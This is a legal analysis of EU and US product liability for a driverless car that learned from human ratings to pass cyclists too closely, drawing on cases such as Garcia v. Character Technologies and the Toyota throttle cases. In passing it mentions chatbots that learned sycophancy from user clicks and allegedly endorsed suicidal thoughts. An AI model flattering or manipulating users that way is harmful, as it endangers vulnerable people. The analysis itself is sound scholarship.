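For the close pass, the legal minimum distance helps to settle what people can expect. In a German town, the public is surely entitled to expect a driverless car to leave the same 1.5 metres that a human driver must leave. Where the law sets no distance, the court has to decide how a safe car would pass.

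The ratings would give a developer a weak argument about what the public expects, even though many people judged the close pass and liked it. Recital 30 calls for an objective test of what the general public is *entitled* to expect, and people may be entitled to more safety than a group of raters preferred. The raters also judged the gap on a screen, not from the bicycle.

According to recital 32, which comes closest to addressing learned behaviour, people can legitimately expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer whose design gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should still be liable when the product's behaviour does harm. This is at most a partial answer to the responsibility gap, the argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine has learned. The sentence on liability follows from one about products that learn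 *after* they reach the market, whereas a car that finished its training before release has developed nothing new since. The recital also cannot remove the requirement in Article 5 that the product be defective.

The cyclist does not need Recital 32 if the car already had the habit when it was sold. In that case the car lacked the safety people could expect, starting from its first day on the road, and the ordinary test in Article 7 is enough. The recital is more useful against a developer whose car keeps learning from passengers' ratings after the sale and gradually starts to pass cyclists more closely.

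Under Article 7(3), a product cannot be found defective solely because a better product or update exists, so a new version that gives cyclists more room when passing does not by itself prove that the old version was defective. This protects developers that improve their cars after an accident, but the cyclist can still use the improvement alongside other evidence, such as tests of the old version.

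#### Evidence from other cars

The cyclist may also be able to use the behaviour of other cars as evidence of a defect. In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13), decided in 2015, health insurers sought to recover the cost of replacing pacemakers and implanted defibrillators that belonged to product groups with a potential fault. The Court of Justice held that a device could be defective because it belonged to such a group, even if nobody had found the fault in that device. The Court stressed how vulnerable the patients were and how dangerous a failure would be.

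Recital 30 now states a similar principle for products from the same series as one already proven defective. All cars running version 4.2 of a driving system contain the same trained model, so there is a strong argument that they belong to the same series. If tests showed that version 4.2 often passes cyclists at 70 centimetres, the court could find the car in the cyclist's case defective without repeating the tests on it.

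The principle has two limits in this case. It covers only the defect, so the cyclist still has to show that a close pass caused the accident. And a developer that retrains its model every few weeks may argue that each version is a separate series. Tests of version 4.3 would then be weak evidence about version 4.2, unless the cyclist could show that both versions shared the behaviour.

### Obtaining the guideline and the scores

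Article 9 lets the cyclist obtain the developer's records once a case is in court. The cyclist must first present enough facts and evidence, such as bicycle camera footage, a witness statement and a hospital report, to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose any relevant evidence it has.

The most useful documents would be the car's log of the pass and the results of tests with cyclists. The cyclist could also ask for every version of the rating guideline, the scores that raters gave to paths near bicycles and any objections from test drivers. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, so a court would probably reject a request for every rating the company had collected, while a request limited to scenes with cyclists would have a much better chance.

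The developer might also have to produce new documents. Under recital 42, evidence includes documents the defendant creates by compiling or classifying what it already has. The cyclist could therefore ask for a table of each rated path's clearance and score, even if none existed. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate.

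Rating guidelines are likely to be trade secrets, but that alone doesn't entitle the developer to withhold them. The court can limit who reads them, order redactions or close part of a hearing. The developer also has a right to evidence, and could ask for the cyclist's camera footage or phone records to show that the cyclist had swerved.

Records held by a labelling firm are harder to obtain. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so whether the firm has to hand over its raters' individual answers depends on national law. If the developer's contract entitles it to those records, the cyclist can argue that they are at the developer's "disposal", the word used in Article 9.

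A developer that deleted its ratings before the accident may have nothing to disclose. The directive lets the court presume a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has. National rules on lost and destroyed evidence would determine the consequences of the deletion. A company that kept the records it relied on when approving the product would be better able to defend itself than one that kept none.

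### What the court can presume

Article 10 requires the cyclist to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. It then lists situations in which the court presumes the defect or the link, unless the developer proves otherwise.

| What the cyclist shows | What the court presumes | How well it fits the close pass |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Well, if the developer withholds the log or the test results |
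| The car broke a mandatory product safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Well for a driverless car in a country with a minimum distance |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | Defect | Poorly, because the car was working as trained |
| The car was defective and the injury is typical of that defect | Causal link | Well, if the car hit the rider or the rider fell as it passed |
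| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Mainly useful if the log does not settle what happened |

The second presumption could be the most valuable, because the EU's approval rules require a fully automated vehicle to obey local traffic law. This arguably makes the German minimum distance a product safety requirement, although a developer could object that it is a rule for drivers. The rule is plainly meant to protect cyclists from this kind of injury. No court has yet ruled on this reasoning, and it would be less certain for a car that needs a human driver's supervision, because those approval rules do not cover such cars.

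The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The European Law Institute points out that a court must have some idea of what a product should never do before applying this presumption. A driverless car that drove straight into a visible cyclist would probably qualify, but one that passed the cyclist at 70 centimetres might not, because many human drivers do that every day.

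The last presumption seems written for AI. Recital 48 names machine learning as a source of complexity, and adds that a claimant should not have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. The cyclist then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. This helps considerably in Germany, where a court normally has to be convinced that a disputed fact is true. But the developer could fairly reply that measuring the distance between a car and a bicycle is not excessively difficult. The presumption would help more if the log were unclear or the car passed closely only in a rare combination of circumstances.

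The cyclist doesn't have to prove which ratings taught the car to pass closely. The causal link in Article 10 is between the defect and the injury, and the defect is the close pass. The difficulty of tracing a behaviour to particular training examples therefore mostly doesn't matter in a strict liability claim against the developer.

The directive leaves other questions about causation to national law. Suppose the cyclist fell without touching the car, and there was a pothole at the same spot. The European Law Institute notes that member states differ on what happens when either of two causes might explain an injury, and on how strong the proof has to be. The cyclist's chances may therefore depend on the country where the case is heard.

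Causation is even harder to establish for a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users. The European Law Institute thinks a companion chatbot offered to consumers would clearly be a product. But if the chatbot encourages someone to do something dangerous, the injury depends on that person's own decision as well as on the software, unlike the cyclist's fall after the close pass. National law determines whether the developer is still responsible.

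### The developer's defences

Once the cyclist has established a defect and a causal link, the developer can escape liability only by proving one of the defences in Article 11. An obvious one for a learned behaviour is the development risk defence, which requires the developer to show that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" made the defect impossible to discover. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the ignorance of the developer's own staff is no defence.

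No available method can reveal every habit a large model has learned. That would be the developer's best argument, but the defence concerns the particular defect that caused the harm, and a test with a dummy cyclist and a tape measure would have revealed it. The defence might succeed for a behaviour that appears only in circumstances no one had reason to test, but the developer would still have to show that the defect was undiscoverable, not merely unlikely to be found.

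This defence also becomes harder for the developer to use over time. The relevant period lasts as long as the car remains within the manufacturer's control, and under Article 4 a manufacturer has control while it can supply updates. Even if a close pass was undiscoverable at launch, it would become discoverable once cyclists had complained or road logs had recorded it. Member states may also keep existing national rules that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, or introduce new exclusions for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them.

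Another defence is that the defect probably did not exist when the car reached the market. A developer might raise it if the car left cyclists plenty of room at first and began passing closely only after an update trained on customers' ratings. But under Article 11(2), a manufacturer remains liable for later defects that result from software within its control, including updates and any failure to supply an update needed for safety. The European Law Institute expects the same outcome when a system becomes defective through its own continued learning, which typically results from how the manufacturer designed it.

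The developer is in a better position if the car's owner failed to install an update that would have corrected the habit, because Recital 51 treats the installation as beyond the manufacturer's control. The developer cannot use this excuse for a taxi fleet it runs itself.

Type approval is not a defence either. Article 11 exempts a company when the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, and under recital 49 compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. The rules on driverless cars allow a developer to train on ratings, but they do not require its car to pass a cyclist at 70 centimetres.

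The last defence relevant here protects a component maker who followed the instructions of the company that built the whole product. If a carmaker dictated the rating guideline to a software developer, and that guideline made the driving system pass too closely, the developer could escape liability to the cyclist, who could still claim against the carmaker. A labelling firm that faithfully applied its client's guideline could use the same defence, provided it counts as a component maker.

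### Are ratings a component or only information?

The directive has no category for ratings. Under Article 4, a component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible", as long as it is integrated into a product or connected to one. Recital 13, however, excludes information and the content of digital files from what counts as a product. The labelling firm could therefore be strictly liable for defective ratings if they are a component of the car, but not if they are only information.

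There is a reasonable case for calling the ratings a component, because the definition is broad and includes intangible items, and training data resembles a raw material from which the developer makes the driving model. Ratings might qualify without being a product themselves. Recital 36 requires a component to be a product when someone integrates it outside the manufacturer's control, which implies that other components need not be. Data can also fall within the directive as part of a related service, which is a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. The preamble's example is live traffic data in a navigation system.

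It is difficult to describe the ratings as "integrated" into the car, because a driving model normally uses them only in training, whereas a navigation system uses its traffic data during the journey. The finished car contains numbers that the ratings helped to adjust, but not the ratings, and it would drive the same way if the labelling firm deleted every score. A rating is like an inspector's report that leads a factory to change its machines, because it affects the product without becoming part of it.

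The Court of Justice ruled on liability for harmful information in *Krone* (C-65/20), decided in 2021 under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish to aching joints for two to five hours, when the author meant two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a severe skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unconnected with the paper it was printed on.

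*Krone* would not help the car's developer. The European Law Institute distinguishes between a system that only displays information and one that causes harm through its own functions. It adapts the horseradish case to a social network whose AI system shows users another person's mistaken recipe, and thinks the network would not be liable under the directive. The network could be liable if the system wrote the recipe itself, or had learned to select the versions with the longest treatment times. A car that steers too close to a bicycle causes harm through its own function, whatever information it learned from.

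The ruling is more useful to the labelling firm. Like the newspaper's columnist, the firm supplied judgments, and someone else, here the developer, decided how to act on them. The comparison is imperfect because a reader can think about advice before following it, while training software processes ratings automatically. Still, the comparison and the problem of integration together make "information" the better description of ordinary ratings. The Court of Justice has not decided the question, and a court that wanted to protect injured people could reasonably read "any item" more broadly.

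A firm that sells a reward model takes a greater risk. A reward model is software and therefore a product. If the car uses it on the road to choose between paths, it is also a component of the car. If the developer used it only in training, the cyclist could still argue that it was a defective product that caused the injury, as a faulty machine tool might. The cyclist would then have to prove that the reward model made the car pass closely, which is difficult because it requires tracing the behaviour through training. Suing the developer would usually be easier.

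The individual raters are less likely to be held liable than either kind of firm. They do not develop or sell the car's software, and the directive imposes liability on manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not on everyone whose work affected the product.

### Dividing the cost

Bad ratings don't reduce what the developer owes the cyclist. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability stays the same when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If some raters ignored the guideline and gave every path a 9 to finish sooner, and this helped make the car defective, the developer still has to pay in full. The rule spares the cyclist a long argument about what happened inside the training project, and the company that could have checked the ratings bears the loss.

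However, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A cyclist who swerved into the car's path without looking, or who was riding at night without lights, might receive less compensation.

When several companies are liable, Article 12 makes each of them responsible for the whole amount. If the cyclist's losses come to €200,000, the cyclist can claim all of it from the carmaker, the software developer or the importer, but can collect it only once. This protects the cyclist if one of them is insolvent. A company that pays can seek a contribution from the others under Article 14, and national law determines the shares.

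As an exception, a carmaker cannot seek recourse from a software supplier if it waived that right in their contract and the supplier was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market. Under the EU's usual definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The cyclist can still sue both companies, and Article 15 prevents any contract from limiting their liability to the person they injured.

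The right of recourse in Article 14 applies only between companies that are liable under the directive. If ratings are mere information, the developer cannot use this right to recover money from the labelling firm and would have to rely on its contract or on national fault rules. Developers therefore have good reason to specify in the contract how carefully the firm must apply the guideline and what it will owe if it doesn't.

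### When retraining makes a new product

A developer may retrain its car on new ratings many times after selling it. The directive treats a substantially modified product as new, but retraining does not always count as a substantial modification. If product safety rules define when a change is substantial, that definition applies. Otherwise, the change must both alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and either create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

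Retraining that makes the car leave cyclists more room would normally fail the second condition, because it reduces the risk. An update that narrowed the usual gap from 1.5 metres to 70 centimetres would meet it. For the developer to claim that it had foreseen this update, its risk assessment would have to cover the change in performance, not just regular retraining. A plan to retrain every month doesn't show that the developer expected the car to start passing bicycles at half the distance.

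Whether an update is substantial makes little difference to most claims against the original developer, which is liable for defective updates within its control either way. It matters a great deal when the car is old, because the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the car reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The cyclist also has only three years to sue after learning, or being in a position to learn, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible.

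Suppose a car went on sale in January 2027 and an update in 2035 made it pass cyclists more closely. If the car injures a cyclist in 2038, the original ten-year period has ended. The cyclist can claim under the directive only if the update was substantial, which would have started a new period in 2035. Otherwise the claim has expired, even though the software that caused the injury is only three years old.

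The same test might bring older cars under the new rules. Recital 40 treats a car that is substantially changed by an update or by continuous learning as made available when the change happens. A cyclist could argue that a car sold in 2025 and substantially changed by an update in 2027 became a new product after the starting date. The argument fits the recitals, but the directive's article on older products doesn't mention updates.

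Someone who retrains a product can also become liable as its manufacturer. This happens if, for example, a taxi firm buys cars and retrains their software on its passengers' ratings without the developer's consent, and the change is substantial. The firm can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the retraining did not affect. If the developer authorised the retraining, the modification was within the developer's control, and the developer remains liable too.

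### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leaves to national law

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside this law in September 2022. It would have helped people who claimed that someone's carelessness had caused harm through an AI system. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

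The cyclist's claim for a defective car has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, so the withdrawal doesn't weaken it. The withdrawal mainly affects claims against people and companies that the product liability directive doesn't cover. A cyclist who wanted to sue a labelling firm for careless ratings would need to prove fault under national law, with whatever access to evidence that law provides. The same applies to losses outside the directive, such as a delivery company's lost income after the car injures one of its riders.

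The European Law Institute proposed a common EU rule of liability for companies that break product safety law, but the legislators did not adopt it. The directive does not replace claims based on contract or fault, so the cyclist can bring one alongside the product claim. Its rules on evidence do not apply to those claims, and the proof the cyclist needs against a careless rater, labelling firm or developer still varies between member states.

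## Proving a design defect in the United States

If the car injures a cyclist in the United States, the rules for the claim depend on the state, because no federal statute covers product liability in general. State courts developed most of these rules case by case. Many courts borrow from the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not binding unless a court adopts it.

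Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces how courts came to recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes one bottle explode. A design defect is a danger in the blueprint itself, so every unit shares it. A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning, but a warning in the owner's manual would not reach a cyclist. The close pass looks most like a design defect, although the "blueprint" is partly a set of numbers that training produced.

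### Is a trained system a product?

Strict liability applies only to products. A car is clearly a product, and its driving software comes with it, so the cyclist should have little trouble meeting this requirement. It is a serious obstacle for someone harmed by a chatbot, because US courts have long refused to treat information as a product.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked wild mushrooms using an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. It said aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, were different because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what its makers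 intended.

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned a formula that New Jersey used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime or miss a court date. A man whom the state had released before trial allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son, and she sued the foundation that developed the formula. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the formula was not a product because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and because recommendations are neither physical goods nor similar to them. The ruling is not binding precedent.

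A driving model is easy to distinguish from the encyclopedia and the formula because it steers the car itself. The mushroom pickers and the New Jersey courts received information and then decided what to do.

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Chatbots are harder to classify. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The judge's examples of possible defects included missing age checks, no way to report problems, and characters that the company had programmed with human mannerisms.

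A learned behaviour such as sycophancy is hard to classify as either expression or a defect in the app. One flattering answer is expression, but a general tendency to flatter, acquired from training on users' clicks, looks more like a defect. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, read the ruling as covering how the chatbot was designed to interact with users, including "reinforcement loops". The judge's examples were more concrete, and she did not rule on training from ratings. She also had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Character.AI has since settled, so no jury or appeals court tested the decision.

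The company had also argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words as speech. The judge was not prepared to accept this so early in the case. She quoted Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question, from a 2024 Supreme Court case, about whether any human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI system. A developer that insists nobody chose a learned behaviour therefore makes it harder to defend that behaviour as expression. The developer can still invoke its users' right to receive speech, as the judge allowed Character Technologies to do, but it must first show that the output is speech.

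#### Social media and the cases against ChatGPT

Courts have also disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but it did not consider the claimants' product liability claims because the court had dismissed them in 2023. The court's reasons included that platforms are intangible and that everyone uses them differently. Another judge let product liability claims against Snapchat proceed in 2024 and called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". A federal judge handling similar cases looked at individual features and held that some were close enough to physical goods to count as products.

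In SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, Morgan Mitruka of the California Constitution Center argues that the 2023 court confused a product with its output. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and a platform's software is the same for everyone even if each person sees different posts. The argument applies quite well to a chatbot, since millions of people use the same trained model. But the objection about speech remains, because a chatbot injures people through its words.

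Sharkey proposes that, instead of applying the tests of tangibility and service, courts consider whether the claim concerns something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm. This would bring many AI systems within product law, but courts do not generally apply this rule.

The largest test is now under way in San Francisco, where a court brought twelve cases together in February, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Although the court's order is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordinating the cases did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues in Florida that it is not. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes the company's request that a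 federal court dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting.

State governments have mostly relied on other legal claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety, a claim a state can pursue without proving a product defect. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

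#### Driverless taxis and labelling firms

A company that runs its own driverless taxis could argue that it sells rides, not cars. Courts applying California law have split on a similar argument from Uber, with two state courts considering its app part of a transport service and a federal court treating it as a product. Uber's cars, however, have human drivers. Mitruka counts an autonomous vehicle as a product because an engineered system has replaced the driver's judgment, and a court could reasonably agree.

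A labelling firm has a better chance of avoiding strict liability. Sharkey quotes a California court's description of a service as "direct human action or human performance", which fits rating paths on a screen. Under the Florida law that applied in Garcia's case, a company can be liable for a defective component, or for substantially taking part in integrating a component that makes the finished product defective. The judge let Garcia pursue Google on this basis because she alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the chatbot and helped to integrate it. A firm that only sells scores does much less, so the cyclist would probably have to prove that it was negligent.

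### Naming a safer design for something nobody designed

Once the car counts as a product, the cyclist has to show that its design was defective. Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, requires the cyclist to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that without it the car was "not reasonably safe". Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this requirement in full. But most courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and a practical alternative is strong evidence in that comparison.

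The alternative design for a behaviour learned from ratings can be a change in training or an addition to the finished system, just as it might be a guard over a blade for an ordinary machine. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that different training data or techniques can count as an alternative design.

| Alternative | What the cyclist's expert could propose | Likely reply from the developer |
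|---|---|---|
| Rating guideline | Deduct 5 points instead of 2 for a pass within 1.5 metres | The car learned the habit from human driving, so the ratings made little difference |
| Training weight | Give measured clearance more weight than the raters' scores | The car would brake too often |
| Rater pool | Recruit more people who cycle | They might have given the same scores |
| Filter | Remove close passes from the training recordings | Too few examples of narrow roads would remain |
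| Hard rule | Reject any path that comes within the minimum distance | The car cannot always measure the gap correctly |

The hard rule is usually the cyclist's best choice. An expert can add it to the same trained car, run the same scenes and measure the difference. Testing any of the other changes properly means retraining the car, probably several times. The developer would also struggle to argue that a hard rule is impractical, because Waymo's cars already run a separate check on every planned path.

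Under the Restatement's official comments, a qualified expert's testimony can be enough, without the cyclist having to build the safer car, if it shows that the developer could have adopted the alternative design when it sold the car. But the expert must consider the overall effect of the change, because a rule that saves a cyclist by making the car brake suddenly in fast traffic may endanger someone else instead.

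Cost matters too. Herbosch compares the test to the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, under which a precaution is worth taking if its burden is less than the harm it would prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one close pass in a million injures a cyclist and the average injury costs $200,000. Each close pass then has an expected cost of 20 cents. If the passengers' time is worth $20 an hour, waiting behind the bicycle for 36 seconds also costs 20 cents. A hard rule that prevents these injuries easily passes the test if the average wait is 10 seconds, but fails if it is two minutes.

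These figures are invented, a jury would rarely calculate this precisely, and weighing passengers' time against a broken wrist is uncomfortable. But the calculation shows which evidence each side needs. The cyclist wants to show that injuries are likely and waits are short, and the developer wants to show the opposite.

Herbosch objects more generally that a developer cannot foresee and test every possible crash, and that another round of training would nearly always improve an AI system a little. A court cannot call every car defective because its developer could have trained it longer. This objection is strong when a crash involves an unusual combination of events, but weaker when a car is overtaking a bicycle, which is a very ordinary manoeuvre.

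To propose an alternative, the cyclist's expert needs to know how the developer trained the car. US procedure helps because each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Ulmer and colleagues point out that companies may face wide demands for records of design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments even in cases they eventually win. The cyclist could therefore get the rating guideline without first proving that it was bad. But in a state where the cyclist has to prove the alternative, missing records generally hurt the cyclist's case. If the developer never tested another guideline, the expert has no earlier results to build on.

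### What ordinary people expect

Some states offer a simpler test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows a claimant to use this consumer-expectations test or a risk-benefit test. The California Court of Appeal confirmed in *Boos v. General Motors* (2026) that one case can involve both.

The consumer-expectations test would suit the cyclist well. Most jurors have overtaken a bicycle or ridden one, and they can decide that 70 centimetres is too close without understanding reward models. The test would also save money, because California does not let claimants use experts to establish what an ordinary consumer expects. The Ninth Circuit repeated that rule in *Braverman v. BMW of North America, LLC* (2023).

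But courts often refuse to apply this test to cars. The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) shows the risk of relying on the test alone. Mallory Harcourt left the key to her new Model X inside the car with the doors open. Her son, aged two and a half, climbed in, put it into gear and drove it into her, breaking her leg and pelvis. The car had no start button, so he only had to press the brake and move the gear selector before pressing the accelerator.

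Harcourt argued that ordinary people do not expect a toddler to be able to drive a car. The trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective, but held that she had chosen the wrong test, and the appeal court agreed. Tesla's safety system combined several features, including an optional PIN and automatic braking of the motor, and consumers had no settled expectations about how it should work in those circumstances. Harcourt had given up her claim under the other test, risk-benefit, before trial, so she had no claim left.

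The appeal court identified two main situations in which consumers have minimum expectations. One is a familiar safety device in a familiar setting, such as a handrail on a bus. The other is an extreme failure, such as a car that explodes while stopped at traffic lights. Courts have gone somewhat further and applied the test to air bags and a collapsing car seat, but not to a roof in a rollover crash.

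A close pass falls between these examples. The developer would say that a safe gap depends on speed, road width and oncoming traffic, so ordinary people cannot know what its software should do. The cyclist could reply that drivers make this judgment every day, and that California law normally requires them to leave a bicycle at least three feet (about 91 centimetres). The cyclist's argument seems better than Harcourt's because it concerns one visible distance rather than the interaction of several hidden safety features. After *Harcourt*, though, a careful lawyer would also bring a risk-benefit claim.

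### Barker v. Lull and the developer's burden

California's risk-benefit test is more favourable to claimants than section 2(b). It comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which a worker was injured while operating a high-lift loader. The state's Supreme Court held that the claimant has to show only that the product's design caused the injury, and that the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court placed this burden of proof on the maker largely because it has most of the technical evidence.

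The jury can consider how serious the danger was, how likely it was to cause harm, and whether a safer design was feasible. It can also consider what that design would have cost and whether it would have made the product worse in other ways. The cyclist would normally still propose an alternative, such as a hard rule on distance, but the developer would lose if the jury remained undecided.

That is a particular problem for a developer that never recorded a decision about cyclists. Suppose it trained the car on ratings, saw a good average score and released the car. At trial it has to show why passing at 70 centimetres was better than leaving more room, but nobody compared the two. It can pay experts to run the comparison after the accident, which the law allows because the test concerns the product rather than the care its maker took. But jurors may well distrust a justification that the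 company sought only after being sued.

A developer that recorded which settings it rejected, and why, is in a stronger position. Even if the car still passed some cyclists closely with the chosen settings, the records give the jury figures to weigh.

Records can also hurt the developer's case. If an engineer had emailed a warning that the guideline scored a near miss the same as a hesitant wide pass, and a manager had kept the guideline to avoid a delay, the cyclist would show the jury that email. The developer might then face punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. But a company that avoids keeping records for this reason makes it harder to meet its burden under *Barker*.

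When neither side knows how a different guideline would have changed the car's driving, the side with the burden of proof may lose. That is the cyclist under section 2(b) and the developer under *Barker*.

### The Toyota throttle cases

Two cases about Toyota's electronic throttle suggest that the cyclist would not necessarily have to find the fault inside the software. The cars ran conventional code that engineers had written line by line, but even experts with access to it could not say exactly what had happened in a particular crash.

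In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when, by her account, it sped up and would not stop. The car hit an embankment, seriously injuring Bookout and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota blamed driver error, suggesting that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Long skid marks supported her claim that she had tried to brake.

Her side relied on two software experts. Michael Barr, whose team examined Toyota's source code under tight security, testified that an error in a single bit of memory could stop one of the programs that ran the engine. That program controlled both the throttle and several of the safeguards against throttle faults, so one failure could leave the throttle open and disable those safeguards. If the driver was already braking, one remaining safeguard might not act until they released the brake. In tests on Camrys, engineers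 deliberately stopped the program and found that the driver could lose control of the throttle.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University criticised how Toyota had developed the software. He counted about 10,000 global variables, which are pieces of data that many parts of a program can change. Using them makes errors hard to trace, and good practice in safety-critical software is to have almost none.

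Neither expert could prove that a memory error had occurred in Bookout's car, because such an error disappears when the engine is switched off and would have left no record. NASA engineers, who had studied Toyota's electronics for the government, had not found an electronic fault that explained drivers' reports of sudden acceleration, but they could not rule one out. The two experts had shown that the software could cause a crash like this one, and argued that it was the most likely explanation.

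In October 2013 the jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and the same amount to Schwarz's family, and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for others. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict did not identify a particular fault in the code, and a jury's verdict sets no precedent.

Earlier that month, James Selna, a federal judge in California, had refused to end a case over a similar gap in the evidence. Ida St. John had crashed another 2005 Camry in Georgia, and her experts could not identify the precise software fault either. Selna held that a reasonable jury could infer from the crash and the software's weaknesses that a defect had caused the acceleration. He decided only that the evidence was sufficient for a trial, and did not rule on whether Toyota was liable.

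#### When a court can infer a defect

Section 3 of the Restatement contains a similar rule, often called the malfunction doctrine. A court or jury can infer that a defect caused an accident, without proof of any specific defect, if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes were not solely responsible for it. If a new car's steering fails on its first drive, for example, the driver doesn't have to find the broken part.

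The doctrine helps most when a product plainly fails to do its job. A driverless car that hits a clearly visible cyclist from behind could qualify, even if nobody can explain why the trained model did it. The developer could still point to another cause, such as a cyclist who swerved or an owner who had damaged a sensor.

The doctrine, like the EU's presumption about obvious malfunctions, is much less useful for the close pass, because the car was working as trained. A jury could not infer from one close pass that the car had malfunctioned.

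The cyclist does not need such an inference. Bookout's experts were looking for a brief event that had left no trace and that they could not recreate naturally, whereas a learned habit repeats itself. The cyclist's expert can run the same version of the software through a few hundred test passes and measure the distance the car keeps. That distance is the design defect, and the expert can prove it without knowing which numbers in the model produce it.

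The Toyota cases would be a closer match for a rare learned behaviour. Perhaps the car passes too closely only when low sun, wet tarmac and a child's bicycle trailer occur together, and the log lacks the detail to recreate the scene. The cyclist would then need evidence like Barr's and Koopman's, showing that the software could behave this way and that the developer's methods were likely to miss it. A vague guideline or a lack of tests with trailers might support that argument, but would not prove the cause alone, just as the 10,000 variables did not.

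### Could bad ratings be a manufacturing defect?

If the cyclist proved a manufacturing defect instead, they would not have to propose a better design or show that its benefits justified its cost. Under the Restatement, a maker is liable for a product that departs from its intended design even if the maker took all possible care.

Herbosch argues that inadequate training data could fall into this category. The argument depends on what counts as the product. On a broad view, the product includes the algorithm and the whole training process, so the data is part of the design. On a narrow view, the product is only the finished system, the parameters and operations that turn camera images into steering. Training then resembles production, the data resembles a material used in the factory, and bad ratings would resemble a defect in that material.

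Herbosch's reasoning is partly economic. The tests for design defects largely depend on whether the developer acted reasonably, so the victim bears the loss when a reasonable developer's system does harm. Strict liability would shift that loss to the developer and give it more reason to improve its data. But Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law treats training data as a manufacturing defect, and that AI systems can go wrong for reasons other than bad data.

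The obvious objection to calling the behaviour a manufacturing defect is that every copy behaves alike. A manufacturing defect usually affects only an occasional unit, such as a cracked bottle, whereas every car running the same version passes cyclists at the same distance. It is therefore hard to say that any one car departed from the design.

This objection is weaker than it seems. A contaminated ingredient can spoil a factory's entire output without changing the recipe. Under *Barker*, a product has a manufacturing defect if it differs either from other supposedly identical units or from "the manufacturer's intended result". A fleet of identical cars could meet the second definition if the developer intended them all to leave more room.

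The rating guideline would be good evidence of that intention. Suppose it set a deduction of 5 points for any pass within 1.5 metres, but raters hurried and gave most close passes a 9. The trained car would then differ from what the developer intended, and Herbosch's argument would be fairly strong. If the guideline set a deduction of only 2 points and the raters followed it exactly, the result came from the developer's plan and is better described as a design defect.

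A developer could reply that it intended only to build a car that raters would score highly, and that it succeeded. This defence would be unattractive if the company had also promised the public a car that keeps cyclists safe, but it might work if the company had never written down how much room the car should leave cyclists. The missing requirement would then help the developer against a manufacturing claim but make the design harder to defend under *Barker*.

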